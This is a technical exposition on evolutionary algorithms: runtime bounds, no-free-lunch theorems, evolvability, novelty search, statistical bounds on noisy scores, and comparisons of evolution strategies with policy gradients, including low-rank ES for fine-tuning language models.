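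Suppose the fitness function counts the ones in the string, and *s* bits are wrong. The probability that mutation flips one of these bits and nothing else is *s* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is at least *s*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is then at most *en*/*s*. Adding these bounds from *s* = *n* down to *s* = 1 gives roughly *e*·*n*·ln *n*. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives a bound of the same order from the expected progress per step.

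For 100 bits, the formula gives about 1,250 evaluations. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) derives the smaller terms. Including them, with the values in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), lowers the expected number to about 1,070. Correcting the last wrong bit takes about 270 of these, because only one mutation in 270 flips that bit and leaves the others unchanged.

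According to *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017), counting ones is the easiest function with a single optimum for this algorithm. Other functions on the same strings take far longer to optimize. The lower rows of this table follow from results that Doerr collects in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020).

| Fitness function | Expected evaluations | For *n* = 100 |
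|---|---|---|
| Counting ones | about *e*·*n*·ln *n* | about 1,070 |
| Counting ones, with a gap of three bits before the top | order of *n*³ | order of a million |
| Needle in a haystack | about 1.58 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Trap | order of *n<sup>n</sup>* | order of 10<sup>200</sup> |

To cross the gap, a single mutation has to flip three particular bits. The needle function gives every string zero except the one with all ones, so the algorithm accepts every child and moves at random. On average, it takes longer than a program that lists all 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings. A trap function gives higher scores to strings with more zeros, except that the string with all ones gets the top score. The algorithm soon reaches all zeros and then needs a mutation that flips every bit. This is the worst case, because any string can produce the optimum with probability at least *n*<sup>−*n*</sup>.

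The selection rule can make even counting ones hard. Frank Neumann, Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt showed that the simple genetic algorithm with proportional selection and no crossover almost always needs exponential time for this problem. Scores within a population are usually close, and a string with 52 ones is only 1.08 times as likely to be selected as one with 48. That advantage is too small to stop mutation from pulling strings back towards half ones. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) reports that Oliveto and Witt extended the result to crossover, for fairly small populations. Even reaching a score a fixed percentage above *n*/2 takes exponential time.

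Hwang and colleagues cite other functions where crossover does help: an algorithm with crossover solves them in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*), while the (1+1) algorithm needs exponential time.

### No free lunch

No algorithm is better than another on every fitness function. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible functions. Even an algorithm that looks for a maximum by always moving downhill does as well on average as any other. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores, gives every function the same weight, and counts only evaluations of candidates not already tried.

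A small case shows why it holds. There are four strings of two bits, and if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. Suppose an algorithm tries 00 and gets a 1. Eight of the functions fit that result, and in four of those, 01 also scores 1. The same is true of 10 and 11, so the first result gives no information about where to look next, and neither do later results.

This result depends on weighting all functions equally. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version that also covers smaller sets of functions. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling the scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The needle functions, one for each possible position of the needle,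 form such a set. Any algorithm that never evaluates the same candidate twice needs (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find the needle.

Few sets of functions are closed in this way. With two-bit strings and scores of 0 or 1, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the numbers of candidates and scores grow. Igel and Toussaint add that realistic restrictions break the condition. For example, a set is not closed if neighbouring candidates never differ in score by as much as the best and worst. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

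So the theorem doesn't rule out that evolving robots works better than guessing. A small change in a controller's weights often changes its behaviour only a little, and an algorithm that searches near good controllers can exploit this. But when the theorem's condition fails, it follows only that some algorithm has an advantage on the problem, and that may not be the algorithm in use.

### Which functions can evolve

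In *Evolvability* (2006), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted to know which mechanisms evolution can reach with realistic resources. He describes an organism that meets conditions described by *n* yes-or-no variables, such as whether certain chemicals are present. An ideal function gives the best response to each condition. The organism gains a point when its response matches the ideal one and loses a point when it doesn't. Its performance is its average score over the conditions it is likely to meet.

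In each generation, evolution tries a limited number of mutants and tests each on a limited sample of conditions. If some mutants beat the present organism by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about equally well replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with high probability. The numbers of mutants, samples and generations may grow only polynomially with *n* and with the accuracy required, and the tolerance must be large enough to distinguish improvements from sampling noise.

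Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, which are true when all of certain variables are on, are evolvable if all conditions are equally likely. Parity functions, which depend on whether an odd or even number of certain variables are on, are not evolvable. The table shows the difference for two relevant variables, giving the share of conditions in which a rule agrees with the ideal function.

| Organism's rule | Ideal: *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> both on | Ideal: exactly one of *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> on |
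|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Yes if *x*<sub>2</sub> is on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes if *x*<sub>1</sub> is on | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| The ideal rule | 1 | 1 |

In the conjunction column, a partly correct rule scores better than an irrelevant one, so selection can build on it. In the parity column, every wrong rule scores the same as random guessing, so the scores give no guidance on which of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible subsets of 100 variables is correct.

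A learner that sees individual conditions with their correct responses can find a parity function quickly by solving a system of linear equations, but evolution in Valiant's model gets only a performance figure for each mutant. Vitaly Feldman later proved that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it from correlational statistical queries, in which the learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how well it correlates with the ideal one. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains this result and describes Varun Kanade's extension to recombination, which can reduce the number of generations when a learner could ask many of its queries at once.

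*Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla, November 2026) answers a question that Valiant left open. It considers rules that combine several conjunctions with "or", such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>, or *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>7</sub>". These rules contain no negations, so switching a variable on never turns a yes into a no. A partly right rule can therefore do better than chance, unlike with parity. The paper proves that these rules are still not evolvable when all conditions are equally likely. Getting within 1 per cent error on the hardest cases requires the number of performance estimates, divided by the square of the tolerance, to grow faster than any polynomial in *n*.

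The limit holds however the organism is encoded and however much computation is done between generations, so a better mutation operator cannot remove it. It arises because the scores carry so little information. Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues note that their result does not rule out fast learning from individual labelled examples. The result also does not cover every evolutionary algorithm, because some use more than the score. Valiant mentions algorithms whose mutations depend on current inputs, and others that act on exponentially small improvements.

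### A fitness function that leads away from the goal

Trap functions are artificial, but a sensible-looking fitness function can have the same effect. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles, four for the direction of the goal, and a neural network that controlled its movements. The fitness function rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to pass through areas of much lower fitness to reach the goal.

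Lehman and Stanley compared this function with novelty search, which selects parents without regard to the goal. Novelty search scores a robot by how far its final position is from the nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones. A robot that ends somewhere new scores highly, even if it is further from the goal. As a control, a third group of runs selected parents at random. All three groups used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

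| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selection for closeness to the goal did no better than chance. The fitness function was highest at the goal, but the population gathered in dead ends, where every small change in behaviour lowered the score. Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations on average when it succeeded, and even in the medium maze it was three times as fast as selection for closeness.

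Novelty search's success depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened the hard maze to the empty space around it, robots could end up in endless new places without learning to navigate. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Lehman and Stanley also chose to compare robots by their final position, which suits a task about reaching a place.

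Quality-diversity algorithms, which came later, reintroduced fitness. They look for a varied collection of good solutions by having each individual compete on fitness mainly with others that behave like it. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) shows that one can write these methods as ordinary genetic algorithms with a transformed fitness score.

### Why the best score is too high

Most agents receive noisy scores. A robot's success rate over 100 episodes depends on its ability and on luck, such as in its starting positions. For a robot chosen in advance, good and bad luck balance out on average. But the robot with the best score out of many probably had good luck, because picking the highest score favors lucky robots.

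Suppose that 10,000 agents all have a true success rate of 50 per cent. If each runs 100 episodes, the best measured rate will be about 69 per cent, purely by chance. With 1,000 episodes each, it will still be about 56 per cent.

When agents differ in ability, part of the winner's lead over the average is real. Suppose that true success rates follow a bell curve around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that luck adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, about what 100 episodes give. On average, ability then accounts for half of any lead, so an agent that scores 70 per cent has an expected true rate of 60 per cent. In general, ability's expected share of a lead is the variance in ability divided by the sum of the variances in ability and luck. As a population converges, its members differ less in ability, so luck accounts for more of each lead.

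Noisy scores also undermine the practice of storing a copy of the best agent, which made the genetic algorithm converge. If the program never retests the stored agent, one with a single very lucky score can keep its place over better agents. Fresh tests remove the bias from the winner's score, and they matter just as much for programs evolved with language models.

### A bound for held-out tests

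A held-out test uses episodes that played no part in evolving or choosing the agents. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states in general form, limits how misleading such a test can be. If an agent runs *m* independent episodes, the probability that its measured success rate differs from its true rate by *ε* or more is at most

2 exp(−2*mε*²).

With *N* agents, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most *N* times as large. Setting 2*N* exp(−2*mε*²) to 0.05 and solving for *ε* gives

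*ε* = √(ln(40*N*) / (2*m*)).

For 10,000 agents and 1,000 episodes each, ln(400,000) is about 12.9, and *ε* is √(12.9/2,000), or 0.080. With 95 per cent confidence, all 10,000 measured rates, including the winner's, are therefore within about 8 percentage points of the true rates. A winner that measured 95 per cent would then have a true success rate of at least 87 per cent in episodes of this kind. The 6 points due to luck in the earlier example are within this margin.

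The margin grows slowly with the number of agents, from 4.3 points for one agent to 9.4 for a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, and a margin of 1 point for 10,000 agents takes about 64,500 episodes each. Picking the winner first and then running it alone on 1,000 new episodes takes fewer episodes and brings the margin down to 4.3 points.

For rare failures, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit. An agent with a failure rate *q* completes 1,000 episodes without failing with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>1000</sup>. With 10,000 agents, one can be 95 per cent confident that every agent with a perfect record fails less than about 1.2 per cent of the time, which still allows up to about 12,000 failures in a million uses.

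All this requires that the agents exist before anyone looks at the test results. The agents can all be tested on the same 1,000 episodes, but those episodes must not influence their evolution. Suppose an experimenter evolves a population of 100 agents for 100 generations and scores all of them on one fixed set of episodes. This also produces 10,000 agents, but the first generation's scores determine which agents make up the second. The population can adapt to peculiarities of those episodes, and the calculation would have to cover every agent the search might have produced.

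*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* discusses this problem as adaptive data analysis. One remedy is to add a little random noise to every reported result, which limits how much later choices can depend on any single episode. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly with the square root of the number of results, rather than its logarithm. Drawing new episodes for each generation avoids the problem entirely but requires many more episodes.

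The bound also covers only situations drawn in the same way as the test episodes. Two maze robots might each succeed in 95 per cent of tests, all run in one maze with the goal in one place, although the first steers by its goal sensors and the second makes a fixed series of turns. If someone moves the goal, the second robot will probably fail almost every time, and no number of further tests in the original setup would have revealed the difference. Because the calculation uses only counts of successes, it gives both robots the same margin, as it would a third that reached the same count by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule.

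## Theory: how evolutionary updates differ from policy gradients

A genetic algorithm can copy any kind of genotype. Modern evolution strategies (ES) instead calculate a new genotype from many scored variants, so the genotype must be a list of numbers, such as a network's weights. The resulting update looks much like a policy gradient, and the same step of calculus produces both.

### Noise in the parameters

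An ES keeps one list of parameters *θ*, the parent. In each round, the program draws *N* random vectors *ε<sub>i</sub>*, whose entries come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It builds the variants *θ* + *σε<sub>i</sub>*, where *σ* is the size of the noise, and runs each variant for a whole episode to get its total score *F<sub>i</sub>*. Then it moves the parent, with a step size *α*:

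*θ* ← *θ* + (*α* / *Nσ*) Σ *F<sub>i</sub>* *ε<sub>i</sub>*

Suppose a controller has the weights 1 and 2, and *σ* is 0.1. One variant has the noise vector (0.5, −1) and scores 12, and another has (−1, 0.3) and scores 8. In practice, programs first subtract the mean score, here 10, which leaves 2 and −2. The weighted sum is 2 × (0.5, −1) − 2 × (−1, 0.3) = (3, −2.6). Dividing by *Nσ* = 0.2 gives (15, −13), so a step size of 0.001 moves the weights to 1.015 and 1.987. The poor variant's score counts as much as the good one's, but because it is negative after the subtraction, it moves the parent away from that variant.

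To see why this works, let *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) be the bell curve from which the variants come, centred on the parent. Their average score is *J*(*θ*) = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) d*x*. Only *p<sub>θ</sub>* depends on *θ*, and the derivative of any positive function equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm. Therefore

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*F*(*x*) ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*)] = (1/*σ*) E[*F*(*θ* + *σε*) *ε*],

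because the logarithm of a bell curve has the derivative (*x* − *θ*)/*σ*², which is *ε*/*σ*. The update estimates this average from *N* samples, and at no point does anyone differentiate the score *F*.

Since *ε* averages to zero, subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the average update, and it usually makes individual updates less erratic. If the constant is the parent's score, each term contains a finite difference, which is the change in score over a step of finite size. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the gap between the updates with and without this subtraction shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size.

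### Noise in the actions

A policy gradient varies the actions instead, so the calculation starts from the probability of an episode. This is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on *θ*. For an episode with *T* steps and total reward *R*, the same calculus then gives

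∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R* Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*|*s<sub>t</sub>*)].

Suppose a policy with one parameter turns left with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θ*</sup>), which is one half at *θ* = 0. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn. If the agent turns left, right and left, and its total reward is 2 above the usual, the gradient estimate is 2 × (0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the next update makes left turns more likely. This basic formula gives all three actions equal credit, even though the right turn may have produced the entire reward. Most practical versions use the timing of rewards to assign credit more accurately, for example by ignoring rewards that came before an action.

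### What each method needs

| | ES | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Parameters, changed once per episode | Actions, drawn afresh at every step |
| Derivatives | None of the network or environment | Each action's log-probability with respect to the parameters |
| Reward information | One total per episode | A total, or separate rewards with their timing |
| Memory | Enough to run the network | Also the intermediate values for calculating derivatives |
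| Traffic between machines | One score per variant | A full gradient |

A policy gradient gets its derivatives by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network after each run. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that evolution strategies save about two thirds of the computation per episode by skipping this step. Their machines also exchanged very little data, because each had the random seeds of all the others and could rebuild their noise vectors, so it only had to receive their scores. This let the researchers use 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, which took 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

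For language models, the methods differ less in how they assign credit. Evolution strategies (ES) are usually compared with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two updates side by side. GRPO standardises the answers' rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same weight. Like ES, it therefore doesn't credit individual steps. ES standardises the scores of whole models in the same way.

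ES still condenses its results into far fewer numbers than GRPO does. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), ES ran 30 variants of the model on 200 prompts each, which gave 6,000 answers but only 30 scores for the update. GRPO sampled 8 answers per prompt, so one pass through the prompts gave 1,600 answers, each with its own weight in the update.

### Episode length and number of parameters

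Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two estimates. If both methods explore equally, each estimate's variance is roughly the variance of the total reward times the variance of the log-derivative. For a policy gradient, the log-derivative is a sum over all *T* steps, so its variance grows almost in proportion to *T*. In the turning example, each term is 0.5 or −0.5 and has a variance of 0.25, so the total is 25 over 100 turns and 250 over 1,000. For ES, the log-derivative is *ε*/*σ*, so its variance doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

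This comparison assumes that the total reward hardly correlates with any single action. Policy-gradient methods can also reduce the problem by giving less weight to distant rewards, or by training a second network to predict future reward, though both can bias the gradient estimate. Salimans and colleagues tested ES on the video game Pong with agents that chose an action every one, two, three or four frames. The agents learned about equally fast in all four cases.

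ES is instead sensitive to the number of parameters, *d*. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates the error in ES's gradient estimate when the score changes linearly with the parameters and the program tests each noise vector by both adding it to the parameters and subtracting it from them. With *N* noise vectors, the mean squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the true gradient. With a million parameters and a thousand noise vectors, the error is typically about 32 times as long as the gradient.

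The better choice therefore depends on the task. In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019), the bound on samples for methods that vary actions grows with the fourth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 16. The bound for methods that vary parameters depends only on the number of parameters. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020), in *Exploration in Action Space*, conclude that varying actions is preferable when the number of parameters needed to solve the task exceeds the number of action dimensions times the episode length. For a robot that controls two wheel speeds over a 500-step episode, the threshold is 1,000 parameters.

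A problem can need far fewer parameters than the network has. Salimans and colleagues describe a linear model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and ES with suitably smaller noise and steps behaves exactly as before. Something similar seems to hold for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a few directions accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Ba and colleagues find that larger pretrained models need smaller ES populations, the opposite of what their parameter counts would suggest.

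### Smoothing a step

ES can improve a score that has no useful derivative. Suppose an agent has a single parameter *x* and scores 1 if *x* is above zero and 0 otherwise. At *x* = −1, the slope of this function is zero, so gradient ascent, which moves parameters in the direction of steepest increase, would leave *x* unchanged. With *σ* = 1, a variant scores 1 whenever its noise exceeds 1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. The variants' average score is the area under a bell curve to the right of that point. The slope of this average with respect to *x* is the height of the curve at the same point, (1/√(2π)) e<sup>−1/2</sup>, or about 0.24, so ES moves *x* upwards.

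| Noise *σ* | Variants that score 1 | Slope of the average score at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 |

With noise of 0.25, only about one variant in 32,000 crosses the step. In a population of 1,000, every variant would nearly always score zero, so the update would be zero too.

A policy gradient also smooths the score, by averaging over random actions. If *x* were the mean of a single noisy action and the episode lasted one step, the smoothed score would have the same slope of 0.24. The methods differ in longer episodes because an ES variant keeps its altered parameters throughout, while a policy gradient draws new noise at every step. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for ending up far to its left. An ES variant whose weights happen to favour left turns may get there, but with a policy gradient's independent noise,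 random turns to the left and right mostly cancel out.

### Parameters with good neighbours

Because ES improves the average score of many variants, it can settle on a broad peak instead of a higher, sharper one. Suppose the score at a distance *x* from the top is 10 − 50*x*² on a sharp peak and 9 − *x*² on a distant, broader one. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the average of *x*² for variants centred on either peak is *σ*². With *σ* = 0.1, the variants average 9.5 on the sharp peak and 8.99 on the broad one. With *σ* = 0.2, the averages are 8.0 and 8.96. The broad peak has the higher average once *σ* exceeds about 0.14.

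*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this effect on several two-parameter landscapes. One was a hill with a small hole of zero fitness at its top. With *σ* = 0.16, the ES parent settled in the middle of the hole, the worst place on the hill, because most of the variants landed on the high ground around it. With *σ* = 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as gradient ascent did. On a rising, steadily narrowing ridge, ES with large noise stopped partway, while gradient ascent followed the ridge to its end.

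Large noise helped ES when a strip of zero fitness separated the parent from a region of higher fitness. ES crossed the strip because some variants landed beyond it. When Lehman and colleagues removed the higher-fitness region, ES stayed where it was. Gradient ascent with momentum, which keeps moving in directions that helped before, also crossed the strip, but it moved into the zero-fitness area even when there was no higher fitness beyond it.

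They then tested the effect on the simulated humanoid, using networks with about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks each with ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method, until all of them walked about equally well. They added random noise with *σ* = 0.02 to each network's weights 1,000 times and compared the median score with the original. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust even when the noise was reduced to 0.00224, the mutation size used to evolve them. The genetic algorithm failed to train with larger mutations, which suggests that robust networks are not common everywhere in the search space.

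ES had trained with exactly the noise used in the main test, so its advantage there is expected given its objective. The result confirms that ES with enough noise optimises something other than the parent's own score. It doesn't establish that the robots would cope better with rough ground or a push, and Lehman and colleagues leave open whether robustness to changed weights carries over to other disturbances.

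### When ES approaches gradient ascent

Lehman and colleagues also point out that ES behaves more like gradient ascent as its noise decreases. Networks with more parameters need smaller noise for this to happen. By Pythagoras's theorem, a noise vector with *d* entries of typical size *σ* has a length of about *σ*√*d*, so in a large network even tiny changes to each weight add up to a long step.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this. If *σ* shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as *d* grows, the average ES update converges to the ordinary gradient. The score must be smooth within some fixed distance of the parent, but it may have jumps beyond that. It must also not grow too fast far away, and the lengths of the parameter vector and the gradient must stay bounded as the network grows. In the step example, the jump is at a distance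 of 1 from the parent, and the slope of 0.24 vanishes once the noise is too small to reach the jump.

At the critical rate, where *σ* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, the update can still depend on the score's higher derivatives. Sarkar and colleagues show this with cubic functions, for which the difference between the ES update and the gradient is proportional to *σ*²*d*. If *σ* shrinks more slowly than 1/√*d*, the difference can grow without limit.

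The theorem describes a sequence of ever larger networks, so a single network's *d* and *σ* don't determine which case applies. Researchers fine-tuning models with 7 billion parameters typically use noise of about 0.001. This is 84 times as large as 1/√*d* (about 0.000012), so it seems to belong to the last case. But it fits both the rule *σ* = 7,000,000/*d*, which shrinks fast enough, and the rule *σ* = 0.001 for every *d*, which doesn't shrink at all.

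The theorem does not specify how far a particular network's parameters can move before the slope of its score changes much. The noise vector in this example is about 84 units long. If a typical weight were 0.02, the parameter vector would be about 1,700 units long, and the noise would be about 5 per cent of that length. Whether 5 per cent is a lot depends on the network. If the score is quadratic, however, the average ES update equals the gradient at any noise level, because moves in opposite directions change the slope by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel out.

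Experiments suggest that the reward's response to parameter noise can change from roughly linear to curved during training. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) added noise of several sizes to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Before fine-tuning, the mean reward stayed roughly constant as the noise grew, and the spread of rewards grew in proportion to the noise, as it would for a linear function. After 100 updates, with the number of parameters unchanged, the mean reward clearly fell as the noise grew, a sign of curvature.

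### Worse offspring, better parent

Dailey and colleagues found that the parent in an ES run can keep improving even when all its offspring score worse than it does. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with noise of 0.001 and 30 offspring per update. Many offspring beat the parent at first, but partway through training almost none did, even though the parent's score was still rising.

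They explain this by the geometry of high dimensions. Random vectors with billions of entries have almost the same length, so curvature lowers the score of every variant by a similar amount. Standardising the scores removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between good and bad directions. Much smaller noise, between 0.0001 and 0.00025, did produce variants that beat the parent, but training made less progress. The score fluctuates over very short distances, and at that noise level the fluctuations hid the useful differences.

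A genetic algorithm that keeps its best individual would stop improving if every child were worse. In this kind of ES, by contrast, the scores are weights in an average, and the program discards all the variants, even the best, after each update. The next parent is a new list of parameters that none of the variants had. No variant leaves descendants of its own, so no lineages compete, spread or die out, and reproductive fitness and takeover time have no direct counterpart. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the parent a small step towards the best of the 30 variants, it still improved, but less than with the weighted average.

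Averaging helps because the useful part of the noise vectors adds up while the rest partly cancels, but most of each update is still noise. In the linear case, the part perpendicular to the gradient is √(*d*/*N*) times as long as the part along it, or about 15,000 times for 7 billion parameters and 30 variants. The model can still improve because most perpendicular directions hardly affect its task score.

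Hoy and colleagues tested this account by measuring how far ES moved a model with 4 billion parameters. A pure random walk of *T* steps would cover a squared distance of *α*²*Td*/*N*. With their step size of 0.00075 and 30 variants, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. On the same tasks, GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the model only 1.0 to 1.8, in a direction nearly at right angles to that of ES. The random movement may affect other abilities, since ES lost some general knowledge in these runs and GRPO didn't.

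The linearisation theorem describes the average over infinitely many variants, so even where it applies, an actual ES run need not resemble gradient ascent. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) measured how well ES updates correlate with backpropagated gradients in handwritten digit recognition. According to Dailey and colleagues, the correlation was consistent with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands, far more than the 30 variants now common with language models.

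### Low-rank noise

Large populations require a lot of computing resources because every variant needs its own noise for every weight. A layer of a language model might have a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, so each variant needs nearly 17 million random numbers for that layer alone. Graphics processors (GPUs) then spend most of their time moving these numbers instead of calculating with them.

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for an *m* × *n* matrix from two thin random matrices, *A* with *m* rows and *B* with *n* rows, each with only *r* columns:

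*E* = *AB*<sup>T</sup> / √*r*

With *r* = 1, a variant of the 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs only 8,192 random numbers. For an input *x*, the layer's output is *Wx* + (*σ*/√*r*) *A*(*B*<sup>T</sup>*x*). All variants share the large matrix *W*, so the processor can compute *Wx* for the whole population in one efficient multiplication, then add a correction for each variant that takes little compute. The update is the usual weighted average of the noise matrices. Each noise matrix is very restricted (at *r* = 1, all its rows are multiples of one another), but a sum of thousands of them can change the layer in any direction.

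For models with billions of parameters and large populations, EGGROLL trains about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES and reaches up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model. Sarkar and colleagues prove that its average update approaches that of ordinary ES as *r* grows, with an error proportional to 1/*r*. Under stricter conditions on the noise and the smoothness of the score, the two updates also converge as the number of parameters grows with *r* fixed, even at *r* = 1.

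They used the method to train a small language model from scratch entirely in 8-bit integers, a format that is hard to train with backpropagation. With 1,048,576 variants per update, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. The ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two networks had different designs, so the result is evidence that ES can train such a model, but not that it needs less compute. With only two variants per update, the results were much worse.

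On 16 reinforcement learning tasks with small networks, EGGROLL beat ordinary ES on seven, roughly matched it on seven and did worse on two. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on Countdown. The model reached 35 per cent accuracy, against 23 per cent with GRPO on the same hardware and in the same time. Part of this advantage came from EGGROLL's lower memory use, which let it generate 1,024 answers at once on one GPU, compared with 64 for GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model, too large for their GRPO set-up, improved from 13 to 30 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7 to 33 per cent on those from 2025.

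### What low rank changes

Kaya and Hashemi derived EGGROLL's average update for finite rank and noise. Ordinary ES follows the gradient of the smoothed score, while EGGROLL follows a filtered version of that gradient, which weakens some directions more than others and need not be the gradient of any function. They constructed a score with a strict maximum that the average rank-one update moves away from and the average rank-two update moves towards. The example requires noise large enough to span rises and falls in the score. For a quadratic score, EGGROLL's average update is exactly the gradient at every rank, and for other smooth scores the extra error is proportional to *σ*²/*r* when the noise is small.

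Low-rank noise adds very little random variation for large matrices. It adds 2(*m* + *n* + 1)/*r* to the factor *mn* + 1 in the mean squared error. At rank one, this is an increase of 0.098 per cent for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 26 per cent for a 16 × 16 block. Measurements on 16 × 16 blocks in a real language model agreed closely with the predicted increase. In those blocks, the average of 8,192 noise directions also pointed almost the same way as the backpropagated gradient, though this test changed only 256 weights at a time.

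In full training runs, rank eight gave no reliable improvement over rank one, and each update took 12 to 25 per cent longer. The size of the noise, *σ*, mattered far more than the rank. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the mean reward by 70 to 100 per cent in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

Kaya and Hashemi also changed how EGGROLL uses its evaluations. The published program tests each noise matrix twice, once added and once subtracted. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests it once and compares the score with the average of the other variants. For the same number of evaluations, this halves the mean squared error of the update, but in 13 of 14 settings it made no clear difference to the final result. The gains came from using the saved time for more updates. In about 29 hours, LOO-ROLL made 523 updates to a 14-billion-parameter model instead of 200, and accuracy on 500 mathematics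 problems rose from 44.7 to 52.8 per cent. This fits with what Dailey and colleagues measured: the improvement per update levelled off at around 30 variants. Beyond that point, a more accurate estimate of the direction adds little, and the computation is better used for another update.

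## Experiments comparing evolution with reinforcement learning on the same tasks

### Video games and simulated robots

The first large comparisons used Atari video games. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues ran evolution strategies (ES) on 51 games and compared its scores with those of A3C, a policy-gradient method that plays many copies of a game in parallel. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It trained in about an hour, mainly because the work was spread over 720 processor cores, while A3C took about a day. But ES used 3 to 10 times as much game play. On simulated robots, ES needed up to 10 times as much experience as the policy-gradient method TRPO on the harder tasks, but as little as a third as much on the easiest ones.

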